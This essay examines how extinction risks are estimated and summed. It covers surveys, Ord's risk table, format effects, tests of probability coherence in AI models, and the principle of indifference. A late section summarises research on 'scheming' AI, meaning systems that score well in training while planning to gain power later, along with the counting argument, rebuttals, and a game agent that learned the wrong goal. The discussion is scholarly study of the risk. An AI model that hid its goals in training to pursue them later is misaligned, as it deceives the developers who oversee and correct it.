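It is too early to tell whether the experts or the superforecasters were closer to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that they did about equally well overall.

### Ord's table and the 2008 survey

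Unlike the tournament's list, the table in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) has rows for unidentified dangers. It covers existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, over the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
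| Other risks of human origin | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| All other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| **Sum of the rows** | | **19.0%** |
| **Total risk, as Ord gives it** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

The rows add up to more than the total, as in the laboratory experiments. But this isn't inconsistent if Ord's figures are net probabilities, meaning the chance that each danger would end humanity's prospects if it were the only one. If the risks are also independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17.8 percent, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. Ord says his numbers are only meant to show the right order of magnitude, so we shouldn't expect a closer match.

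The "unforeseen" and "other" rows contribute 5.3 of the 19 points, more than engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change combined. The remaining rows add up to 13.7 percent, so without these two, Ord's list would fall short of his total, as the tournament's did. Anyone who gives unnamed dangers as much probability as Ord does should expect a list of familiar causes to fall well short of the total.

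The 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom shows a similar shortfall. The median estimates for extinction before 2100 were 5 percent each for superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 4 percent for all wars, 2 percent for an engineered pandemic, 1 percent for nuclear war and 0.5 percent for a nanotechnology accident. Natural pandemics and nuclear terrorism together added less than 0.1 percent. The estimates sum to 16.6 percent if nuclear war is left out, since "all wars" already includes it, while the median for extinction from any cause was 19 percent.

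If we treat the 2008 figures as independent risks, they combine to 15.6 percent, which leaves 3.4 points of the overall estimate for everything else. That seems reasonable for a form that had no category for other causes, but these are medians from a small group at one conference, so the match could be partly luck.

None of these sources shows anything like the woman's 2 percent for the whole and 6 percent for the parts. One reason may be that their authors and participants considered the causes and the total together, so they could notice when the figures clashed. In most of the laboratory studies, people either judged one part each or judged the parts at different points in a questionnaire. But the missing categories also make subadditivity hard to detect. If a forecaster thinks that unlisted dangers make up half of all extinction risk, but her estimates for the listed causes add up to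 80 percent of her total, those estimates are too high to be consistent with her view, even though their sum is below the total. Readers can see this inconsistency only if the list includes a residual category.

### Percentages or odds

The answer format can affect estimates far more than how a survey groups the causes. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public with college degrees how likely human extinction is by 2100. The median was 5 percent when it asked for a percentage, and hundreds of thousands of times lower when it asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

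The institute changed two things at once, however. According to AI Impacts, the people who answered "1 in X" first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The drop could therefore come from the examples, the format or both. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader suspects the format, because people mostly see percentages in everyday questions, such as who will win an election, and odds in lotteries. Another suspects the examples and proposes a test that would show mostly rare events to people who answer in percentages and more common ones to people who answer in odds. Odds don't always lead to tiny estimates, since Ord's table lists his risks as "1 in X" and he still arrived at 1 in 6.

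AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that AI researchers who answer "5 percent" mean something far smaller. A person who believes the chance is 0.0001 percent and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave much higher answers, which are hard to interpret as attempts at a tiny number. And those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who hadn't, although they had presumably had more practice with small probabilities. These are good reasons to trust that the typical researcher saw a real risk, but a direct test would be better. A staff member at the institute expects experts to be less sensitive to the format than the public, while a reader replies that "less" could still mean a thousandfold difference.

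Estimates also depend on which summary figure is used. In earlier polling of Americans by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the most common estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1 percent, but the median was about 15 percent. Comparing the most common answer for one cause with the median for another would therefore show a difference even if the answers for both causes were identical.

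The effects of scale and grouping can also combine. Suppose someone thinks each of five causes has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending humanity, but considers 1 percent the smallest sensible answer on a percentage scale. She will give 1 percent to extinction as a whole and 1 percent to each cause, so the causes will total 5 percent. With odds, she could write 1 in 20,000 for the whole and 1 in 100,000 for each cause, and the estimates would agree. A fair test of grouping must therefore use the same scale and the same examples for the whole and its parts.

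### More recent estimates

The forecasting website Metaculus combines its users' predictions and updates them over time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 Metaculus put the probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, of which AI contributed about 3 percentage points. Hadshar lists an older Metaculus forecast that gave a 1.9 percent probability to an AI catastrophe killing more than 95 percent of people by 2100. The estimate for AI seems to have risen, although the two questions may define near-extinction differently.

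The newer figures leave about 2 percentage points for all causes other than AI. But the paper presents AI's 3 points as a portion of the total, so the parts add up automatically and can't show whether the forecasters were consistent. *The Economics of p(doom)* also sets the Metaculus estimate beside Ord's 1 in 6, which it describes as the probability of human extinction by 2100. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe and covers a slightly longer period, so part of the difference between 5 and 16.7 percent comes from comparing different categories.

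## Do AI models give consistent probabilities when outcomes are regrouped?

In the survey of AI researchers, different people answered the broader and narrower questions about extinction, so nobody could tell whether any one person was inconsistent. AI models are easier to test because a researcher can ask the same model every version of a question in separate sessions, where it has no access to its earlier answers. The basic test is to ask for probabilities over a list of options, merge or split some of them, ask again, and compare the probability of each broader option with the total for the narrower options it contains. The researcher doesn't need to know the right answer, because additivity requires the two to be equal.

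In a similar early study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 for separate probability judgments about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. The probability of A plus the probability of "B but not A" should equal the probability of "A or B", but the models' estimates for the two parts usually added up to more than their estimate for "A or B". People make the same error, as the sampling model of human judgment predicts. Larger models made smaller errors, though none was fully coherent. Zhu and Griffiths favor the sampling explanation but note that answering 50 percent to every question would produce a similar pattern.

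### Merging options on a list

In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) tested *vision decision models*, which answer multiple-choice questions about images by giving each option a probability instead of writing text. One question asked where a guitar was in relation to a dog. The smallest model gave 98 percent to the correct answer, "upper left". When the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, the model gave that option 31 percent and chose "center" instead.

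The test covered 1,050 questions and 3,427 merged options. On average, the smallest model gave a merged option 11.5 percentage points less than the sum of its members' probabilities. In 31 percent of cases, the merged option got at least 5 points less than its most probable member, which breaks the part-whole rule as well as additivity. These errors were about equally common on questions the model had originally answered correctly and incorrectly.

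A pull towards equal shares can't explain the worst cases, in which a merged option gets a lower probability than one of its members. Merging two of n options raises the equal share from 1/n to 1/(n − 1), and the merged option should also gain the second member's probability, so the equal-shares formula never produces this result. Noh and colleagues found that the smallest model treated a merged option more like an average of its members. Of their four predictions for the merged option's strength, the geometric mean was the most accurate and the sum was the least accurate. For strengths of 90 and 10, the geometric mean is 30. People seem to average in a similar way when a question names an atypical example.

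Larger models in the same family made smaller errors on average. The five models ranged from 0.85 billion to 26 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The shortfall was about 9 points in the three middle sizes and 5.4 points in the largest. A broader measure, *partition violation*, is the amount of probability that would have to move between options to make the regrouped answer match the original one. It ranged from 10.2 to 16.4 points across the five models and didn't fall with size up to 8.4 billion parameters.

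### Training for consistency

Fine-tuning the smallest model, which means training it further on correctly labelled questions, raised its accuracy from 60.8 to 66.6 percent but did not make its probabilities more consistent. The average shortfall grew slightly to 12.3 points, and partition violation rose from 14.8 to 19.3. Fine-tuning makes the model more confident on each question separately, but does not require its answers to different groupings to agree.

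Noh and colleagues developed a method called CORE that adds this requirement. It first sets one target distribution for the original options, made up of 70 percent of the untrained model's own answer and 30 percent of the correct answer, softened so that wrong options keep a little probability. It then asks the question in several forms, with the options reordered, merged, split into groups, removed or added to. Each merged option's target is the sum of its members' targets. An invented example with three options, of which A is correct, shows the arithmetic:

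| Option | Model's answer before training | Target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 64% |
| B | 30% | 21.5% |
| C | 20% | 14.5% |
| "A or B", when merged | not used | 85.5% |
| "B or C", when merged | not used | 36% |

A model that matches every target must be additive on these questions, whatever probabilities it originally gave. In the smallest model, CORE lowered partition violation from 14.8 to 5.8 points and raised accuracy to 67.1 percent. The best rival method trained on the same regrouped questions reached 9.4 points. The average probability of the model's top choice barely changed, so the improvement did not come from spreading probability more evenly across the options. Some of the remaining 5.8 points came from sensitivity to the order of the options, which would produce a violation of about 2.4 points even in a perfectly additive model.

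The shared target matters more for consistency than the correct answers do. Training without the correct answers reduced partition violation to 5.5 points, although accuracy reached only 64.3 percent. The training also worked on new wordings such as "either" and "any of", but less well on options joined by a slash, where the violation was still 11.7 points.

Noh and colleagues listed the members of every merged option. They did not test broader names, such as "left half" or "extinction from any cause", which a model has to interpret before it can add up the members' probabilities.

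### Broad categories with their own names

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested named categories on two systems, using 2,500 short texts such as customer requests. Jev is a commercial decision model, and Laya is a small open one. Each system gave probabilities for a set of broad categories and, separately, for all the specific labels within them. Depending on the dataset, making the two sets of probabilities agree would require moving an average of 22 to 35 percentage points between categories for Jev and 42 to 69 for Laya.

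Some of the disagreement between Jev's specific and broad answers came from ambiguous category names. For a request for help with an electricity bill, Jev assigned all its probability to the specific label "pay bill". Among the broad categories, it favored "utility" and assigned no probability to "banking", the dataset's category for bill payments. These answers violate additivity only if "banking" includes paying an electricity bill.

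Joy also tested a method of classifying texts that starts with broad categories. It multiplies the probability of each category by the probability of each label within it, then chooses the label with the highest result. On a dataset with 150 types of request in ten categories, this lowered Jev's accuracy from 91.0 to 68.1 percent but raised Laya's from 23.1 to 44.4 percent. Whether starting with broad categories helps therefore depends on the system, and an inconsistency alone doesn't show which answer to trust. Reordering the same specific labels also changed Laya's top choice in more than 60 percent of comparisons, so grouping can't explain all of its disagreements.

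### Do the errors resemble human subadditivity?

People's separate probability estimates tend to total about 100 percent for two possibilities but more for three. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether Jev and Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, show the same pattern. They used 160 texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. They asked about each label in a separate yes-or-no question, and also asked whether each label did *not* apply.

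Qwen's probabilities were obtained in two ways. The first was to take the probability the model assigned to "yes" as the first word of its answer, and the second was to ask the model to write down a probability.

| System | Average total for the three labels | Average total for a label and its negation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Qwen, first word | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Qwen, written probability | 1.03 | 1.05 |
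| Any coherent system | 1 | 1 |

Jev's total of 1.14 looks like human subadditivity, and the total was above 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. Qwen's first-word total was too low, at 0.71, but when Qwen wrote its probabilities down, the totals were slightly above 1. The 0.71 therefore depends on how the researchers extracted the probability and doesn't show what the model "believes" in general.

Jev doesn't fully match the human pattern either. Under support theory, "either X or Y" should get at least as much probability as "not Z" when X, Y and Z are the only labels. Jev gave "either X or Y" 5 points less on average, and Qwen gave it 6 points less in its first-word answers.

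The sampling model fits Jev's answers only partly. If it adds 14 points to the estimate for an event that never occurs in the sample, it matches Jev's averages of 38 percent for a single label and 62 percent for "either of the other two". But it also predicts 62 percent for "not this label", and Jev's average was 67. The model's estimates can't fall below 14 percent or rise above 86 percent, but some of Jev's did. Jev's inconsistencies were largest when it was unsure and nearly vanished when it was confident, so a fixed adjustment can't describe them.

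Jev can also answer a single multiple-choice question about all three labels, and those probabilities always add up to 1. They differed from its separate yes-or-no answers by an average of 9 points per label. Scaling the separate answers to add up to 1 didn't bring the two sets closer.

### Forecasts by leading models

Forecasts resemble extinction estimates more than answers to image questions do. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests, for example, whether a model's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 1, and measures inconsistency by the profit a bettor could make from it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the betting approach to compare 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6.

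One study divided a stock's next-day return into four ranges and asked AI models separately about all 14 events that can be built from them, leaving out the impossible event and the certain one. Its score is the profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the estimates. The score also equals the smallest amount by which each estimate must be allowed to change for the whole set to become coherent. In one example, a model gave 40.00 and 38.33 percent to two neighboring ranges but 81.67 percent to the two combined, 3.3 points more than their sum. Raising the first two figures and lowering the third by 1.1 points each closes the gap, so the score is 1.1 points.

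Average scores ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, to 19.9 points for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B was released in August 2025 and was not one of the newest models. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, although accuracy varied much less than coherence.

In all five repetitions, 95 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical, so random variation explains little of its inconsistency. Context mattered more. Naming the company and adding a news headline made the forecasts less coherent, and so did some irrelevant remarks, such as the user saying that their gut feeling was about 70 percent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared. In the study by Li and colleagues, however, asking Jev all its questions about a text in one request made no difference. Asking related questions together may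 help only if the model compares its answers.

Other tests suggest that recent general models handle simple cases well. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found that GPT-5's probabilities for two opposite outcomes added up to almost exactly 100%, though it still sometimes committed the conjunction fallacy. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked newer models about combinations such as a keen birdwatcher being both a truck driver and a member of a birdwatching club. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the combination a lower average probability than the unlikely part alone (such as being a truck driver), as probability requires. Asking the related questions in one request lowered the estimate for the combination relative to that part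 by 2.3 to 3.4 points across gpt-6.1-sol, Sonnet and two settings of Gemini.

Jhang also gave four other models problems with three possible answers whose probabilities they could calculate. When asked about each answer separately, the models gave probabilities that added up to an average of 100.3 percent. They showed no general tendency towards subadditivity on these problems, perhaps because they could calculate the probabilities instead of judging them by impression.

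These results are weak evidence about rare events, because most of the tests involve choosing a label for a picture or text, and even the stock forecasts use ranges that returns often fall into. Jev reports probabilities in steps of one percentage point, and none of its 4,320 yes-or-no answers in the study by Li and colleagues was zero. If it never went below 1 percent, its separate estimates for twenty remote causes of extinction would total at least 20 percent. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about stock returns on a single day two, five and ten years ahead, and its inconsistency rose from 0.2 to between 0.7 and 0.8 percentage points. That error hardly matters for a stock forecast, but it is about ten times the 0.074 percent probability that superforecasters gave to extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100.

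## How should probability be divided when the evidence favours no category?

People tend to start from equal shares when they divide probability among listed categories, and some philosophers think this is also the rational place to start. The *principle of indifference* is the rule that possibilities the evidence does not distinguish should get equal probability. Meacham (2013) gives a typical case in *Impermissive Bayesianism*: if all you know is that one of three doors hides a prize, most people would agree that each door should get a probability of 1/3.

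Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, argues for the rule by treating a probability as a measure of how much reason someone has to believe something. If you had less reason to expect the prize behind the first door than behind the second, you would have a reason to prefer the second. You have no such reason, so the two doors must have the same probability.

### One state of ignorance, several answers

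Suppose a woman knows only that AI, a pandemic and a war are the three ways humanity could die out this century. If she divides probability equally between extinction and survival, extinction gets 1/2. If she divides it equally among AI, pandemic, war and survival, extinction gets 3/4, because three of the four outcomes are extinctions. If she instead gives each danger a 1/2 chance of striking and treats the three as independent, survival gets 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, and extinction gets 7/8. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, finds that eighteenth-century scientists assumed both equal shares and independence when they calculated the odds that the planets' orbits had lined up by chance.

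Philosophers call this the *problem of multiple partitions*. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who gave the principle its name in 1921, illustrated the problem with a book whose cover we haven't seen. We have no more reason to think the cover is red than that it isn't, so "red" gets 1/2. The same reasoning gives "black" and "blue" 1/2 each. The three probabilities add up to 3/2, although the cover can't be more than one of these colours.

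The same problem arises with quantities. Van Fraassen describes a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. How likely is it that a cube has an edge shorter than 1 centimetre?

| Quantity with probability spread evenly | Full range | Range for edges under 1 cm | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
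| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes, and we know equally little about the factory in each.

### Choosing one list

Keynes tried to save the principle of indifference by restricting it to alternatives that don't split into further alternatives of the same kind. "Not red" splits into black, blue and so on, so it shouldn't get the same probability as "red". Taken to its limit, this restriction means using the finest partition available.

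Often there is no finest partition, because each category can be split further. Red splits into scarlet and crimson, and any range of lengths splits into shorter ranges. "Extinction caused by AI" can be split by method, by year and by the company that built the system, and "survival" can be split into all the ways a century without extinction could go. If every category gets equal probability, extinction's share depends on how finely the forecaster splits each outcome.

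Where a finest partition does exist, giving its categories equal shares can make it impossible to learn from experience. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines 1,000 ravens, of which we have seen 100, all black. The finest partition has one category for each way of colouring the ravens. Even if black and white are the only possible colours, 2⁹⁰⁰ colourings fit what we have seen, and only one of them makes every raven black. With equal shares, we would be practically certain that some ravens are white. We would also put the chance that the next raven is black at 1/2, however many black ones we had seen.

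Huemer proposes giving equal probability to the possibilities that explain the others. In one of his examples, someone draws a red, blue or green marble, then makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Dividing probability equally between "on" and "off" gives the lamp a 1/2 chance of being on, while dividing it equally among the three colours gives 1/3. Huemer chooses 1/3 because the marble's colour explains whether the lamp is on.

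Huemer treats quantities in the same way. Suppose Sue takes between one and two hours to drive 100 miles, so her average speed is between 50 and 100 miles an hour. If we spread probability evenly over the possible times, there is a 1/2 chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half. If we spread it evenly over the possible speeds, the chance is 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because her speed explains how long the trip took.

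His rule also makes learning possible again. Suppose a process produces either A or B each time it runs, and we know nothing else about it. Huemer holds that the process has some objective chance c of producing A, and that this chance explains the results. He therefore spreads probability evenly over the values of c from 0 to 1, not over the possible sequences of As and Bs. The probability of i As in a row is then the average of cⁱ, which is 1/(i + 1). After i As in a row, the probability that the next result is also A is

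[1/(i + 2)] ÷ [1/(i + 1)] = (i + 1)/(i + 2)

After 98 As, this comes to 99 percent. The simple sampling model of human judgment contains the same formula.

Huemer accepts that in some cases neither description explains the other. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) discusses what seems to be such a case. A glass contains water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. Spreading probability evenly over that ratio gives a 1/3 chance that the glass holds more wine than water. But the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, and spreading probability evenly over that ratio gives a 2/3 chance. The two descriptions differ only in that water and wine are swapped, so nothing about either could justify preferring it.

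The answer for the cube factory depends on how it makes the cubes, which we don't know. Length is the basic variable if a machine cuts edges to a chosen length, but volume is basic if the machine pours a chosen amount of molten iron into a mould. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, finds it unclear how Huemer's rule would apply to this case.

Smithson also argues that the basic level can be divided in rival ways. Huemer's result depends on giving some probability to the hypothesis that the chance of A stays the same over time. A sceptic can add the hypothesis that the chance has been stable so far but is zero from now on. A long run of As fits both hypotheses equally well. If the two start with equal probabilities, and any remaining possibilities give A an even chance, the probability of another A stays below 1/2 however long the run is.

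For extinction, Huemer's rule seems to favour a list of causes over {extinction, survival}, because the causes explain the extinction. But these causes have causes of their own, such as rivalry between states, and nobody knows how to list the possibilities at the most basic level. Huemer suggests using the most basic level one is aware of, and revising after discovering a deeper level. This is reasonable, but it makes a forecaster's starting probabilities depend on how much she has thought about the causes.

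### Is the principle to blame?

In a 2010 paper, the philosopher Roger White attributes the contradictions to mistaken judgments about the evidence. Suppose the evidence supported survival exactly as strongly as extinction, and also exactly as strongly as extinction caused by AI. It would then support extinction caused by AI exactly as strongly as extinction from any cause, which is absurd if a pandemic or a war could also cause extinction. Because the absurdity arises before anyone assigns a probability, White concludes that at least one of the comparisons was wrong and that the principle is not at fault.

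This reasoning assumes that if A and B have equal support, and so do B and C, then A and C do too. Critics reply that we sometimes can't use the evidence to rank two possibilities. If you draw a marble from an urn you know nothing about, you have no more reason to expect black than white, and no more reason to expect black than one particular shade of white. Yet you do have more reason to expect white than that one shade. So having no more reason for either of two possibilities is different from having equal reason for both. If the principle covers only cases of equal reason, it applies much less often than it seems to. Meacham also concludes that White's defence fails.

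Even if White is right, his argument doesn't show which comparison to give up. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* (Gallow 2022) distinguishes a weak version of the principle of indifference from a strong one. The weak version, which Keynes and White hold, requires equal probabilities only when the evidence is symmetric. The strong version, which Richard Pettigrew defends, also requires a person with no evidence to give equal probabilities to all the possibilities they recognise. The weak version can avoid the contradictions, but it gives no probabilities until somebody has established that the evidence is symmetric, which nobody has done for extinction and survival.

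Liu's *How to be indifferent* connects the problem to a dispute about whether evidence always determines a single rational set of probabilities, and defends the principle of indifference separately for each side. If evidence can leave room for choice, two people who divide the possibilities differently may both be rational. Otherwise, even these cases must have one correct answer, however hard it is to find.

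This makes the contradiction count less against the principle, since every theory of evidence has to include a position on that dispute. It helps a forecaster less, because either 50 and 75 percent are both acceptable, or one of them may be correct and she still has to work out which.

### Giving up on equal shares

Norton thinks the principle is sound and that the mistake is to treat complete ignorance as a probability distribution. If we know nothing about which outcome will happen, we should have the same attitude to survival, labelled I, on the short list and the long one. Extinction from any cause also gets I, because it gets the same attitude as survival on the short list. So does extinction from AI, pandemic or war separately, because each gets the same attitude as survival on the long list.

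No probability can do this. If two non-overlapping parts and their combination all have probability p, additivity requires p + p = p, so p must be 0. But then the probabilities of all the outcomes can't add up to 1. Norton reaches the same result by swapping statements with their negations. Someone who knows nothing about a coded message should be no more confident that it is true if a code word turns out to mean "not sea" instead of "sea".

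Norton keeps the part-whole rule but drops additivity. One drawback is that I is not a number, so nobody can multiply it by the size of a loss to decide how much to spend on preventing it. The idea also applies only to someone completely ignorant, and forecasters know a good deal about pathogens and wars. In a later chapter, *No Place to Stand*, Norton adds that weakening additivity leaves another problem: the standard methods need *prior* probabilities, those a person holds before seeing the evidence.

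A less drastic option is to keep ordinary probabilities but use a set of them, so that the estimate for an event is a range. In betting terms, the bottom of the range is the highest price a forecaster would pay for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, and the top is the lowest price at which she would sell one. The statistician Peter Walley developed this approach, known as *imprecise probability*, in detail. A forecaster who knows nothing about extinction has to use a range from 0 to 100 percent. She can't use the 50 and 75 percent from the two lists as the ends of her range, because nothing favours those lists over all the others.

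In a model that Walley published in 1996, the range narrows as evidence comes in. If k of N observed cases belong to a category, its probability lies between

k/(N + s) and (k + s)/(N + s)

where s is a fixed number, usually 1 or 2. With s = 2 and one such case in 98, the range is 1 to 3 percent. The formula doesn't contain the number of categories, so adding lines to the list has no effect.

Our species has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries. With s = 2, the range for the probability of extinction per century would be 0 to about 0.07 percent. This assumes that future centuries resemble past ones and ignores the fact that only survivors can look back. The assumption is fairly reasonable for asteroids, but it doesn't work for AI, which has no such record, so the range for AI stays at 0 to 100 percent.

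A range that wide reflects the lack of evidence but gives little guidance. Walley's approach doesn't require someone with such a range to accept a bet that wins a million dollars if humanity survives and loses one cent if it doesn't. To make a decision, she needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case. The range also never narrows if the set includes probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, because evidence can't change them. Walley's model leaves out those two values and uses s to limit how slowly the others respond to evidence, but evidence doesn't determine what s should be.

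### Do more possible goals make scheming likely?

The principle of indifference matters in practice for a dispute about how AI systems will turn out. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a system a *schemer* if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Training here means *stochastic gradient descent*, a procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps to improve its score. Suppose that developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. The *counting argument* then goes as follows:

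1. A system that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It has to want gold coins, something closely linked to them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because scoring well now helps it get the power to pursue that goal later.
3. So there are, in some sense, more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring systems of other kinds.
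4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith points out that there seem to be infinitely many possible goals, so step 3 requires a *measure* (a way of assigning sizes to sets of goals) rather than a count. Parameter settings could in principle be counted, because a real computer allows only finitely many of them.

He doesn't fully accept the argument, because step 4 assumes that training is equally likely to select each high-scoring model, and he sees no clear reason to believe this. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one and we don't know which food he prefers, it isn't clear whether we should divide the probability by restaurant or by cuisine. Dividing by restaurant makes Bob ten times as likely to choose Chinese food, but he may like Mexican food better.

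Carlsmith also shows that selection can quickly overcome a large majority. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal of another kind. If each step of training can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel that advantage. He understands that training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

He finds a looser version more persuasive, which he calls the "hazy counting argument". A model could become a schemer in many ways, so without a good account of why training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument is informal. Taking other arguments into account, he estimates a 25 percent chance that standard training of a capable, goal-directed system that understands its own situation would produce a schemer.

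### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with an argument of the same form whose conclusion is false. A network *overfits* if it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. To do well on new examples, a network has to compute something fairly specific, whereas one that overfits can give almost any answers to them. Far more networks therefore overfit than do well on new examples, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce one that overfits.

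One example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits by training on 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of rules that fit all 992 problems has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all those rules fail on the remaining pairs, yet trained networks generalise to problems they haven't seen.

Networks can represent the bad rules. Belrose and Pope cite work in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that did almost perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. In one comparison, ordinary training ended at a network with 98.5 percent accuracy on new examples, although it could also have reached nearby networks that scored below 53 percent.

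Belrose and Pope also consider whether Huemer's rule could rescue the counting argument. It might if an AI system had a separate internal goal that explained its behaviour, because the rule would then assign equal probabilities to goals rather than behaviours. They reject that picture and argue that a system learns many habits suited to different situations, and that its "goal" is only a summary of what those habits produce. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

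The parallel works against the strict argument because it shows that an outcome need not be likely even if the vast majority of possible models would produce it. But it doesn't justify the 0.1 percent. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but a probability that low needs positive evidence that training avoids schemers. Belrose and Pope offer such evidence only briefly, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually.

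Carlsmith made a similar point in his reply. He argued that someone who knew nothing about how networks learn would have been right to take overfitting seriously, and that finding out it rarely happens doesn't settle the question of scheming. If we learn that Bob went golfing last week, although his town has far more cinemas than golf courses, we have learned something about his leisure but little about where he eats. To extend the result to schemers, we would have to identify what training favours in networks that generalise and show that schemers lack it. It isn't obvious that they do, because a schemer might pursue the same goal in training and afterwards.

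He also pointed out that equal shares can be sensible when nobody has designed a fair process. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, a probability near 1 in 1,000 for any particular resident seems right. Belrose and Pope answered, in effect, that the principle was invalid. But they gave no other account of why 1 in 1,000 seems right, so their case against all such reasoning is incomplete.

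The dispute later shifted from how many models there are to which ones training tends to find. Some commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay argue that we should count parameter settings. Many settings can produce the same behaviour, and a simple behaviour can be produced by more settings than a complicated one. Counting settings can therefore predict that networks generalise, whereas counting behaviours predicts that they overfit. Carlsmith cites experiments by Mingard and colleagues that fit this idea, in which networks with randomly chosen parameters were more likely to compute simple functions.

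This repairs the counting argument's form, but nobody has measured what share of the high-scoring settings would be schemers. One commenter thinks the share would be large in very capable systems, since scheming is a good way to pursue almost any goal, but doesn't expect the same of a simple game-playing program. If so, experience with ordinary networks is a poor guide to very capable systems. The commenter grants that schemers need extra computation to keep track of their deception, which is some evidence against them, but thinks the extra computation may be negligible.

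An experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) partly supports each side. A program learned to play a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, so good performance in training did hide the wrong goal. But moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem. An enormous number of other wrong goals would still have fitted the new set of training games, and training didn't produce any of them.

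### What a count needs

A short formula separates the counting from the rest of the argument. Among models that score well in training:

odds of a schemer = (number of schemers ÷ number of others) × (average chance of selecting a given schemer ÷ average chance of selecting a given other model)

Counting gives only the ratio of schemers to non-schemers. The strict argument also assumes that training is as likely to select any given schemer as any given non-schemer. If there were 1,000 schemers for every non-schemer, but training were 1,000 times as likely to select any given non-schemer, then training would be equally likely to produce either kind. With infinitely many possible goals, a measure replaces the count, but we still need to know whether training selects goals in proportion to that measure.

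In familiar games of chance, we know roughly how the process produces outcomes. As Belrose and Pope observe, a die lands on each face equally often because people make dice that way. Counting every orientation equally would predict that dice often come to rest on a corner. Van Fraassen describes a case where equal shares led to an impressive prediction. If someone drops a needle on a floor marked with parallel lines two needle lengths apart, the principle gives a chance of 1/π, about 32 percent, that the needle crosses a line, and experiments have confirmed it. The prediction holds because a careless throw spreads the needle's positions and angles about evenly. Someone who carefully lined the needle up with the floorboards would get a different result, even though the possibilities are the same.

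Nothing similar connects a list of extinction causes to what will happen this century. Replacing "engineered pandemic" with separate lines for viruses and bacteria adds a line to the list, but it doesn't make either kind of pathogen easier to engineer.

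## Should a broader category receive greater weight than a narrower one?

Adding items to a list is not a reason to raise a probability estimate. A category's breadth seems to be a better guide. For example, extinction from any cause seems to deserve far more probability than extinction caused by AI, because it covers far more. Whether a broader category does deserve far more probability depends first on whether it contains the narrower one.

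### When one category contains the other

A broader category gets at least as much probability as a narrower one it contains, by the part-whole rule. The difference equals the probability of the part of the broader category that the narrower one leaves out, by additivity. In the running example, this difference is the 2 percentage points for the four causes other than AI.

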